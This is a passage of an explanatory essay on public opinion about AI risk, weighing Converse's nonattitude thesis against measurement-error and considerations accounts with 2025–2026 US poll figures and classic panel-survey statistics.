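# Public Beliefs About AI Risk: Coherent Belief System or Nonattitudes?

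## What a belief system is, what a nonattitude is, and what polls on AI report

Public opinion on AI risk is what ordinary people believe about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, whether to their jobs, their daily lives or the survival of humanity, and what they want governments to do about it. Researchers learn about it almost entirely from surveys. In the United States, large majorities tell pollsters that AI is dangerous, that it will eliminate jobs and that government should regulate it. These answers may not be opinions in the ordinary sense of the word. Since the 1960s, political scientists have disagreed about how far a survey answer reflects something the person already thought, and how far the person forms it when asked. They have argued mostly about older subjects, such as foreign aid and public housing. AI is a harder case in some ways, because the subject is new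 to most people, yet the majorities are very large.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the most alarming figure. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Interviewers reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, so chance in choosing the sample could plausibly have moved a figure by that much in either direction.

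"Could potentially" covers even very unlikely events. The 73% can therefore include both people who put the odds of catastrophe at one in a thousand and people who think it more likely than not, since either could sincerely say they are somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that samples registered voters, asked whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI without mentioning a slowdown. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 60% in December 2025, when Navigator Research (2025) interviewed 1,000 registered voters.

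The question that mentioned a tradeoff won twenty points more support, though one would expect it to win less. Part of the reason is probably that 22% of people were in neither camp in Navigator's figures, compared with 5% in Quinnipiac's. The word "regulation" may also have lowered support. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency, so "independent safety standards" may sound better. The two pollsters also sampled different populations, and the figures alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

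Three pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is based on interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the labels used by the AP's own story, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, which fits the CBS result, but another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems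 until someone can evaluate their safety.

Most people who give these answers do not treat AI as a pressing political issue. In Navigator's October survey, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That is three times the 7% of December 2025 but far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. An issue's salience is its importance to people relative to other issues, and for AI the gap between alarm and salience can be large. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

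Jain's interpretation is "don't care," but there are more charitable ones. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone can believe in a danger but rank it low because he thinks he can't do anything about it, or because he has more immediate worries, such as paying rent. Many of the people who called extinction likely may also believe it so weakly that they would have given a different answer a month later.

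### Converse's comparison of candidates and voters

The terms for distinguishing these possibilities come from Philip Converse, a social psychologist and political scientist at the University of Michigan. An attitude here means a lasting evaluation that a person holds before anyone asks about it. A belief system is a set of connected attitudes and beliefs. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) described its elements as "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence".

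Constraint is the technical term there, and it means how well one attitude predicts another. If you know that a woman wants the government to build more public housing, you may be able to guess her view of federal aid to schools. The more your guess improves on chance, the more constraint there is between the two attitudes. Converse added a version for change over time. Where constraint is strong, a person who changes her mind on one matter will probably have to adjust her view of others too.

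To measure it, he compared people running for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the American public on the issues of that year. The questions covered domestic matters (jobs, schools, housing, fair employment for Black Americans), foreign ones (economic aid, military aid, whether the country should keep out of world affairs), and party preference.

For each pair of questions Converse calculated a correlation, a number that expresses how closely two sets of answers move together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, people who are higher on one question are always higher on the other; at −1 the order is always reversed; at 0, knowing one answer is no help with the other. He used a particular kind, called gamma. Take every possible pair of respondents who differ on both questions. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the person more in favour on one question is also more in favour on the other,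 and $D$ the number in which the order flips. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

These are his averages:

| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

A gamma of 0.53 means that if you predict two candidates will fall in the same order on a second domestic issue as on the first, you will be right about 77 times in 100. For two ordinary citizens, you will be right about 62 times, compared with 50 for a coin flip. If you use the citizens' order on an issue to predict their order on party, you will be right between 55 and 56 times.

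So the public's answers were loosely connected rather than random, since every one of its averages is above zero. The connection was weakest in the area where political commentators most expect to find it. Some of the gap between candidates and the public exists because parties choose candidates partly for holding the party's views, and candidates have to defend those views in public, which gives them practice at making their positions consistent. That explains why candidates score high, but it does little to explain why Converse could infer almost nothing about a voter's views on housing or foreign aid from their party preference.

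### Where constraint comes from

Converse named three sources of constraint. One is logical, as a person who wants the government to spend more, tax less and shrink its deficit holds inconsistent goals. Another is psychological, when one broad idea makes many narrower ones seem to belong together. His example was a belief in the survival of the fittest, which can lead to particular opinions on welfare, business and war without strictly implying any of them.

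Converse attributed the links between people's beliefs mainly to social learning. A small number of politically engaged people combine ideas into packages, and others learn from them which ideas go together. For example, American Democrats of the 1950s tended to favour both welfare programmes and an active foreign policy, though no logic connects the two. Converse observed that anyone who followed politics in the newspapers could have predicted the direction of such correlations, while people who did not follow politics lacked this guidance.

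For AI, the logical source is weaker than it looks. In the Quinnipiac survey, 77% wanted companies to slow or stop, and according to Claims Journal, 69% agreed on the importance of staying ahead of China, so at least 46% of the sample must have given both answers. Those answers may be consistent, since someone may want both things and rank one above the other, hope that China will slow down too, or think that a careful country ends up ahead. The social source is probably weak as well so far. Many candidates of both parties ran against AI expansion in the 2026 midterm elections while the president opposed slowing down, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

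Constraint is a property of a population rather than of any one person. A retired nurse might want strict rules for chatbots, no special rules for self-driving cars and a data centre in her own town, and have an excellent reason for each. If her neighbours combine views on these three issues in every other possible way, for equally good reasons, then nobody can predict one view from another and constraint in the town is close to zero, even though nobody has contradicted themselves. Low constraint in a survey is therefore weak evidence that individuals are muddled, and better evidence that they don't share a way of organising the subject.

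One attitude can predict another only if people disagree, and AI polls show little disagreement. Quinnipiac reports that 91% of Americans think it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Even if that group included all of the 73% who are concerned about human survival, the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two questions could not exceed about 0.52, because so few people fall outside the 91%. Gamma would be 1, since no pair of people would break the pattern. Converse chose gamma partly because it picks up constraint of this lopsided kind. A reported correlation of 0.3 between two AI attitudes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient the researcher used and how lopsided the answers were.

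### Nonattitudes, and two other explanations

Weak connections between answers can have several causes. Converse named the one he thought most important in a 1970 chapter called *Attitudes and Non-attitudes*. A nonattitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Michigan's interviewers had questioned the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues so many switched sides that Converse modelled part of the public as answering at random. People without an opinion still answer because they want to help the interviewer or avoid looking ignorant, and choosing an option takes a second. In the data, their answers look the same as convictions. The term applies to an answer, not a person, since someone with firm views about AI and her own job may have a nonattitude on who should audit AI companies.

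Pollsters can look for nonattitudes by making it easy to have no opinion. AP-NORC's three answers on the speed of AI add up to 99%, so almost nobody declined to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which people could also answer "not sure", and 16% did. The share saying "too quickly" was 63%, close to AP-NORC's 64%, but only 19% chose the right pace and 2% too slowly, compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's survey. The surveys were seven months apart and worded differently, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, people without an opinion about AI's speed mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" in AP-NORC's survey, and they account for little of the majority who said AI is moving too fast.

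*Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) reviewed five lines of research that grew out of Converse's essay. For AI polls, the dispute comes down to three positions. The first is Converse's own nonattitude view, that on many issues a large part of the public has no opinion to report. The second is the measurement-error view, which critics developed from the 1970s onwards. It holds that people do have attitudes, but that a single question with vague words and four answer options measures them badly, and the part of an answer that comes from the question or the moment (the measurement error) hides the underlying attitude.

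On the considerations view, people hold a stock of considerations, reasons or feelings that incline them to one side or the other, rather than one finished opinion on each issue. They answer from whichever come to mind. The best-known statement of this view is John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller called it "essentially a synthesis and extension" of Converse's work, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015), so it builds on Converse even where it disagrees with him. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, illustrates the idea. She told Ortutay and Sanders that AI is "wonderful for certain applications", that it could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, and that its speed doesn't bother her. Her answer to a poll question may depend on which of those thoughts the question brings to mind.

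### Four ways to tell them apart

According to a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, Converse's claim about voters was that the public "does not hold consistent opinions across issues or over time". Researchers can test consistency across issues by checking whether a person's answers to different questions agree, using correlations like those in Converse's table. They can test consistency over time by checking whether the same person gives the same answer later.

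The later answer requires a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Most published trends on AI come from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. Quinnipiac, for example, uses its usual method of random digit dialling, calling phone numbers that a computer generates at random. In April 2025, 56% of its respondents expected AI to bring "a decrease" in job opportunities, and in March 2026, 70% did (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). That is a net rise of 14 points, but nobody can tell from these polls which people changed their answer, or how many moved the other way.

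A flat trend conceals even more. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. That looks like a public that has made up its mind. Now take Quinnipiac's 73% and imagine that every American had a 73% chance of saying "concerned" on any given day, whatever they said the day before. Poll after poll would show 73%, while between any two of them about 39% of people changed their answer. Only a panel survey could reveal it. (The word causes trouble, because AP-NORC draws its samples from AmeriSpeak, a standing pool of people whom NORC recruits by random sampling, and NORC calls that pool a panel too. Drawing a new sample from such a pool for each poll does not make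 a panel survey.)

The third thing to test is wording, using a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. The halves should otherwise be alike, so any sizeable difference in their answers comes from the wording. Pollsters routinely vary the order of answers, which becomes a mild version of this experiment when the halves are compared. For example, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,289 adults whether the country was heading in the right or the wrong direction, and reversed the order of the answers for half of them.

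The last test concerns elite cues, information about where a party, leader or expert stands that people may use to form their own view. A researcher can tell some respondents what the president or a well-known scientist thinks about AI and compare their answers with those of people who were told nothing. Researchers can also wait for leaders to take sides and see whether their followers do the same. Partisans already differ somewhat on AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

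Someone who holds one of the three views should expect results roughly like these:

| Test | Nonattitude view | Measurement-error view | Considerations view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across questions | Weak, and still weak after averaging several questions on each topic | Weak between single questions, strong between averages | Moderate, and stronger when neighbouring questions bring the same reasons to mind |
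| Stability in panels | Many people switch sides in no particular direction | Single answers wobble, averages hold steady | Answers wobble around a personal middle, which shifts when the news does |
| Wording | Large, erratic effects from trivial changes | Small effects, with people keeping their rank order | Sizeable effects in the direction of whatever reason the wording mentions |
| Elite cues | Easy to move in the moment, with little lasting effect | Hard to move without new facts | Followers split when leaders split, the most attentive first |

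Averaging appears twice in the table because it separates the first two views most cleanly. If each answer is a real attitude plus some random error, errors on different questions tend to cancel out, and the average lies closer to the attitude than any single answer does. If there is no attitude behind the answers, their average falls near the middle of the scale and predicts nothing. Averaging can mislead in AI surveys in particular when every question describes a danger, because someone who agrees with everything out of politeness will seem to have very coherent fears. A fair test therefore needs some questions on which a worried person would disagree.

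Averaging is much less useful for choosing between the measurement-error and considerations views, because a person with a stable mixture of hopes and fears about AI will also give varying individual answers with a stable average. The two views differ on the effects of wording. On the measurement-error view, mentioning China in a question about slowing AI down adds a little noise or makes it a slightly different question. On the considerations view, it should shift answers towards faster development, especially among people who already care about both safety and China.

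## The case that many answers about AI are nonattitudes

To explain the side-switching in Michigan's interviews, Converse proposed that on any given issue, some people hold an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. This black-and-white model leaves out people who gradually change their minds. Converse set it out in the 1964 essay and returned to it in the 1970 chapter. It is still the best argument for nonattitudes, because its predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong.

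### The black-and-white model

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether the government should license AI developers, then asks them again two years later and four years later. Twenty have fixed views, ten for and ten against. The other 80 flip a coin every time. Each round, or wave, of this panel survey comes out at about 50–50.

Between the first two waves, though, 40 people in 100 switch sides, since none of the 20 switch and half of the 80 do. To find the correlation, score each "for" as 1 and each "against" as −1. The average score is zero, so the correlation is just the average of each person's first score multiplied by their second. For someone with a fixed view that product is always 1. For a coin-flipper it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages out to zero. So

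$$r = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.20$$

The correlation between the first and third waves is also 0.20, because this calculation doesn't depend on time. If everyone instead had a real opinion but a 40% chance of switching sides every two years, the two-year correlation would still be 0.20. The four-year correlation would fall to 0.04, because some people would have changed their minds once and others twice. Converse's data looked more like the public with coin-flippers, because he could predict people's 1960 answers about as well from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers.

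He also had a sharper test. Under the model, only coin-flippers can switch answers, so the 40 people who switched between the first two waves are all coin-flippers, and their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. The 60 who didn't switch are 20 people with fixed views and 40 coin-flippers who gave the same answer twice by chance. The correlation between their second and third answers should be 20/60, or 0.33.

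Converse first tested this model on the issue he thought most likely to fit it, whether government or private business should handle electric power and housing. Little happened between 1956 and 1960 that would have changed the mind of someone who understood this question, and he suspected that most people had never thought about it. The model implied a correlation of 0.00 among people who had switched answers and 0.47 among everyone else. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

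That is a remarkable fit, but only on one issue, which Converse picked because he expected his model to work there. The model fit the other issues somewhat less well. He attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. This is plausible, but an explanation like this can always be added afterwards.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of this dispute for a National Academy of Sciences panel, tested the model another way. If switchers answer at random, their answers on power and housing shouldn't predict their answers on other issues either. The average gamma between this issue and other domestic ones was between 0.41 and 0.45 among people who kept to the same side, and between 0.09 and 0.13 among those who switched. The switchers' answers were therefore close to random, but not entirely so. Smith concluded that there is a continuum from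 empty guesses to settled opinions, whereas Converse had divided the two sharply.

Critics such as the political scientist Christopher Achen blamed vague questions for the instability, and this question does ask about two industries at once. But vague questions can't explain all of it. Smith cites a panel survey from 1972 to 1976 that asked people how warmly they felt towards various politicians. The correlation between answers given two years apart was 0.72 for Senator Edward Kennedy and 0.45 for Senator Henry Jackson, who was much less famous. The questions differed only in the name. Some people may have changed their minds about Jackson, but it seems more likely that many had no feelings about him to begin with.

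### Why AI majorities need a biased coin

Answers about AI are lopsided, whereas random answers would split evenly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 9% opposed making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Half of any respondents who chose at random would have ended up opposed, so at most 18% of the sample could have been answering that way. On the question about human survival, 25% gave one of the two unconcerned answers, so the limit is 50%.

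Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, raised the same kind of objection to Converse. They rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on public policy, arguing in part that random choices would be evenly spread and the answers were not. Converse replied that random answers don't have to be evenly spread, because the coin may be biased. The model can still hold in that case, but anyone who thinks that most answers on AI safety standards are nonattitudes then has to explain why people without an opinion would nearly all lean the same way.

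### Opinions on laws that don't exist

The best evidence that people can answer survey questions without holding an opinion comes from questions about made-up topics. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area whether they favoured repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which never existed. According to Smith, 33% took a side. When Bishop's team offered "no opinion" as an option, up to 10% still took a side.

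People asked about obscure issues mostly don't answer blindly. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two survey researchers, asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, and 26% to 31% gave opinions. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have guessed from its name that it would control inflation, and supported it for that reason.

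Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith), in *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010), found that a significant minority of Britons would also give opinions on invented policies. They argue that people work out what the question probably means and answer it based on their party loyalties and current political debate, rather than by a "mental coin flip". People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, but people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to, especially if the interviewer had just asked about their interest. Perhaps people find it harder to admit they have no view right after saying that they follow politics.

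Jones, writing in *The Spectator*, described how party loyalty shaped answers to a British poll about repealing an invented act. Labour voters split almost evenly when told nothing about the parties' positions, with 12% for repeal and 11% against. When told that the Conservatives supported repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. When told that Labour supported it, 19% were for it and 4% against.

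The same could happen in polls about AI. Someone who has never thought about how anyone would audit an AI company may hear the words "independent safety standards", like both independence and safety, and say yes. If enough people do this, a poll will show a huge majority who have hardly any opinion about AI policy. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll would then mostly measure how Americans feel about safety and large companies.

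I think we should be careful with this parallel for two reasons. First, two thirds of Bishop's respondents declined to judge the act without being invited to decline, whereas 95% of Quinnipiac's took a side on safety standards. People may find it harder to plead ignorance about something that is in the news every day, but AI at least means something to them. Second, answers that people infer from a question's wording still come from real feelings, so they shouldn't vary at random. Someone who likes safety today will probably like it in two years. Stable answers about AI in a panel survey would therefore be strong evidence against the version of the nonattitude view in which people answer at random, but much weaker evidence against the version in which they infer answers from the wording.

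### Who says "don't know" about AI

More people admit that they have no opinion when the question offers that option. Smith describes an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey that asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative. 4.7% said "don't know" when the question didn't offer it as an option, and 22.4% did when it was offered.

For AI, the most detailed study is Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025), *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*. It used the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, which in 2019 asked 27,382 people four questions about AI. 7.0% said "don't know" when asked whether a service should tell you that it is using AI, and 11.9% did when asked the more abstract question of how to make sure that companies develop AI ethically.

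These averages hide enormous differences between people. Binst and colleagues estimated how likely different kinds of people were to say "don't know" to the question on ethical development. For a male professional aged 25 to 34, with a long education and no trouble paying his bills, the chance was 1.6%. For a farmer or fisherman who was otherwise the same, it was 6.9%. Women, older people and people who left school early were all more likely to say it, and these effects add up. Combining the coefficients in their model, a retired woman over 75 who left school by 16 and has no trouble with her bills had a chance of about 37%. (That assumes the effects work independently of each other, which they may not.)

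Binst and colleagues take their explanation from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In his account, people with high status grow up expecting others to ask for their opinion and listen to it, so they get into the habit of having one, while people with low status learn that politics is not for them. Consistent with this, the gap between social groups shrank considerably once the researchers took into account whether people felt that they understood the world and that their voice counted.

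This helps the nonattitude view, because the young professional's 1.6% need not mean that nearly all such people have worked out what they think about AI ethics. If Bourdieu was right, some of them feel that a person like them ought to have an answer. That would also fit what Sturgis and Smith found about people who say they are interested in politics.

The Eurobarometer evidence is old, however. Binst and colleagues found a similar pattern by age, education and sex in a 2021 survey, but that was also before ChatGPT, and people have had a lot more time to form opinions since. The people who were "not sure" in Pew's February 2026 survey were answering a different question, so their answers don't show whether people have formed opinions in that time.

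Some people who say "don't know" do have an attitude. The 1956 Michigan survey let people say either that they had no opinion or that they were "not sure, it depends". Smith calculated that about 60% of those who didn't take a side had no opinion, and 34% were torn between the two sides. An 80-year-old woman who declines to say how to make AI ethical may have thought harder about it than a professional who picks an answer.

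### Knowledge and priorities

People often have opinions on subjects they know very little about. In the late 1970s, Gallup found that 96% of Americans had a view on how important it was to balance the federal budget, though a quarter didn't know whether it was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Those who called a balanced budget very important were the least informed, with 65% knowing that the budget was out of balance, compared with 85% of those who called it unimportant. Smith suspects that some of the uninformed said "important" because it sounded like the proper answer. The 91% of Americans who think guardrails for AI are important may include many people like that.

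*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a small test of what people know about AI. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, paid 250 people on the survey website Prolific to define AI in their own words. They described it as an imitation of human intelligence, something humans make and program, computation, or a sentient, autonomous being. Everyone then read a version of a one-sentence definition, and all the versions were about finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed.

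If one sentence can change what a fifth of people think AI is, their earlier idea of it can't have been very firm. But this is weak evidence about the public in 2026, because FrameWorks ran the pilot before July 2022, and so before ChatGPT, and collected no information on who the participants were. Three of the four kinds of definition are also reasonable.

The low priority people give AI is better evidence. Smith reports that Schuman and Presser found in national panels that people who considered an issue important gave more consistent answers on it over time. General education and political activity predicted consistency much less well, which counts against Converse's expectation that the politically engaged would be the ones with real opinions. If importance is what matters, an issue that hardly anyone considers important should produce many nonattitudes.

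AI was a low priority for the public until recently. In June 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers argued that prominent warnings of extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, had not raised public interest in regulation. Concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls, yet web searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while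 those about jobs and children did best.

The campaigners, who are looking for a message that works, explain the warnings' failure by psychology. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers that they can't relate to their own lives. The nonattitude explanation is simpler. On this view, most of the 60% who told pollsters that they were concerned had never been concerned, so the warnings had no concern to mobilise. Search data can't settle which explanation is right, since someone can want AI regulated without ever searching for it on Google.

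The argument is now partly out of date, since the share of voters who put AI among their top five issues in Navigator's polls tripled in the run-up to the 2026 midterms. Navigator's figures don't show whether warnings of extinction contributed to the increase, as opposed to concerns about jobs or electricity bills. But AI can clearly become important to people, and by Schuman and Presser's finding, answers about it should be firmer now than they were in 2025. Even so, 79% of voters left it out of their top five.

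### Does ignorance rule out an attitude?

The best reply to this argument is that people can have a view of what a technology does without knowing how it works. Smith points out that both sides of the older dispute could accept the psychologist Louis Thurstone's definition of an attitude as positive or negative feeling towards something, which doesn't require knowledge. Smith's example is the minimum wage. A conservative who believes in free markets can oppose raising it without knowing what it currently is, because she opposes having one at all. Similarly, an illustrator whose clients have started generating their own pictures can have a firm opinion on AI and jobs even if she thinks AI is sentient. The FrameWorks pilot would have counted her as confused, and she is confused about the technology, but she may still be right about what it means for her job.

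How well this reply works depends on the question. People can see for themselves what AI does to their work. But nobody has direct experience of human extinction, and hardly anyone has seen a safety audit, so on those subjects people rely on what others tell them. They can still form real opinions that way, but it is easier to have no opinion about a subject they know only secondhand.

Of the policy issues in Converse's panel, the two about the treatment of Black Americans had the most stable answers, followed very closely by whether the government should guarantee jobs. Answers about foreign aid were much less stable, and answers about power and housing were the least stable. If opinion on AI follows that pattern, most of what people say about AI and jobs probably reflects real attitudes, and nonattitudes should be most common on questions like who ought to audit AI companies.

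## The case that people hold real attitudes that single questions measure badly

Suppose a nurse has thought for years that the government should test powerful AI systems before companies sell them, and that research should continue in the meantime. A pollster asks her in March and again in September whether AI development should slow down. She says yes the first time because she takes "slow down" to mean testing, and no the second time because she takes it to mean a halt. The survey data would show a change of opinion, though her opinion is the same.

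In the best-known reply to Converse, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the Michigan interviews Converse had used and concluded that vague questions and vague answer options accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He called the error "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents" (quoted in Smith).

### Correcting for error

Achen treated each answer as the sum of an attitude and an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the attitudes. If the errors in one wave have nothing to do with the attitudes or with the errors in the next wave, they spread the answers out in both waves without adding anything that the two waves have in common. So the correlation between waves shrinks in proportion:

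$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \text{reliability}$$

(This assumes that both waves are equally reliable. If they aren't, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities takes the place of the single figure.)

If people's real opinions hardly change over two years, with a true correlation of 0.95, and the question measuring them has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This makes their opinions look much less stable than they are. A researcher can correct for the measurement error by dividing 0.475 by 0.5, which gives the true correlation of 0.95.

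The corrected correlation is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. With an estimate of 0.6, the same 0.475 becomes a true correlation of 0.79, which is consistent with a good deal of real change. With an estimate of 0.4, it becomes 1.19, which is impossible. Achen estimated reliability from the three waves of the panel, which make it possible to separate real change from error because real changes of mind accumulate from one interview to the next and errors don't. His corrected correlations over time were large.

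Correlations between issues rose too. The highest were between the two civil rights questions and between foreign aid and keeping out of world affairs. To give liberal answers to both questions in either pair, people had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain these high correlations.

Achen also tested whether the errors came from the respondents, and this became the test that both sides cared about most. If respondents were at fault, some kinds of people should have given much noisier answers than others. But he found that a person's characteristics hardly predicted the amount of error in their answers.

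Achen's account also fits the evidence that seemed to support Converse most strongly. In the black-and-white model, 20 of 100 people have fixed views and 80 flip coins. The results are the same if instead 50 people lean towards licensing AI developers and say "for" about 72% of the time, and 50 lean the other way and say "against" about 72% of the time. Everyone now has a real leaning, yet 40 people in 100 still switch between two waves, and the correlation between any two waves is still about 0.20. Among people who switched, the second and third answers are still uncorrelated, because someone who has answered once each way has given the same evidence about her leaning whichever answer came first. Her second answer therefore doesn't help predict her third. Among people who didn't switch, the correlation between the second and third answers is still 0.33.

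So the close match that Converse found on power and housing could come from people answering at random or from people with a weak leaning answering a bad question. A 72% leaning is weak, and may not deserve to be called an attitude. To separate the two explanations, researchers need several questions on the same subject or a way to identify people with no opinion.

### Averaging many questions

Let the attitude and the error in a single answer have the same variance, 1 each, which makes the reliability 0.5. Now ask ten equally good questions about the same thing and average the answers. The attitude is the same in all ten, so its variance stays at 1. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the variance of their average falls to 0.1. The reliability is now 1/1.1, or 0.91. In general, if one question has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ such questions has

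$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With a true correlation of 0.95 over time, the results are these:

| Questions averaged | Reliability | Correlation between waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few questions.

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers to related questions in the American National Election Studies, the successors to Converse's Michigan surveys. Each average covered a broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, for which they used 25 questions in the 1992–96 panel. The averages were far more stable than single answers. Their stability rose as questions were added, and it could come close to that of party identification, which usually correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between waves. The averages also predicted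 people's votes for president much better than single questions did, which pure noise could not have done. People who knew a lot about politics were only a little more stable than people who knew little, with an average gap of 0.15 in the correlations.

Freeze and Montgomery (2016), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, reached a similar result with a different statistical method, which separates people's attitudes from the effects of how the survey measured them. They found surprisingly stable preferences at every level of political sophistication in panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

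This is strong evidence that most people have some stable attitude, but a 25-question average can only show a broad leaning. Someone whose average on economic questions stays the same for four years has a settled feeling about how much the government should do, but may have no opinion on several of the 25 policies. Similarly, a steady unease about AI would make a ten-question average very stable even if people had no view on who should audit AI companies.

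### Errors across a whole population

Measuring what the public as a whole thinks is easier than measuring any one person's attitude. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors in individual answers cancel out over a large sample, so aggregate opinion can be stable and sensible even when individuals look erratic. If 1,200 people each placed themselves on a scale, and random error varied as much as their real attitudes did, the errors would typically shift the sample's average by only about 3% of the standard deviation of those attitudes.

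Random errors that are equally likely on both sides pull a polled majority towards 50%, because the larger side has more people whose answers can be reversed. If 80% of people favour a policy and one answer in ten is reversed at random, 8 points' worth of supporters are recorded as opposed and 2 points' worth of opponents as in favour, so the poll shows 74% support. Achen noticed the same effect at the ends of a scale, where someone who strongly agrees can only be recorded as agreeing less than she does. If the errors in AI polls were of this kind, the real majorities for safety rules would be larger than the polled ones.

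But errors may not cancel out. Suppose 70% of people have an opinion on safety standards for AI and split evenly for and against, while the other 30% have none, and four in five of those say yes because safety sounds good. A poll would show about 59% in favour. Asking a hundred times as many people would still give about 59%, with a smaller margin of error.

The political scientist Larry Bartels showed in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) that this happens in real elections. He estimated how Americans would have voted for president if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed people of the same age, education, income and so on. Individual deviations from these estimated votes shrank a great deal in the aggregate but didn't vanish. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

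Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, applied the idea to opinion polls. Ill-informed people say "don't know" more often, so better-informed people are overrepresented among those who answer. The ill-informed people who do answer tend to lean the same way as each other. The gap in the Eurobarometer between the young professional and the retired woman over 75 could bias a poll on AI ethics in this way.

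In Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?*, Bartels later accepted that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs but doubted that these are complete and coherent enough to guide government decisions. On that view, averaging people's answers can show how the public feels about AI without showing a preference for any particular law.

### Whose opinions are stable?

The deeper objection is that Achen's correction treats everything in an answer that doesn't last as error and removes it, whatever the cause. People can answer inconsistently because the question is vague or because their own views are. Smith made this complaint in 1981 about Pierce and Rose, who had assumed that attitudes are stable and only the answers vary. Under that assumption, all variation counts as error.

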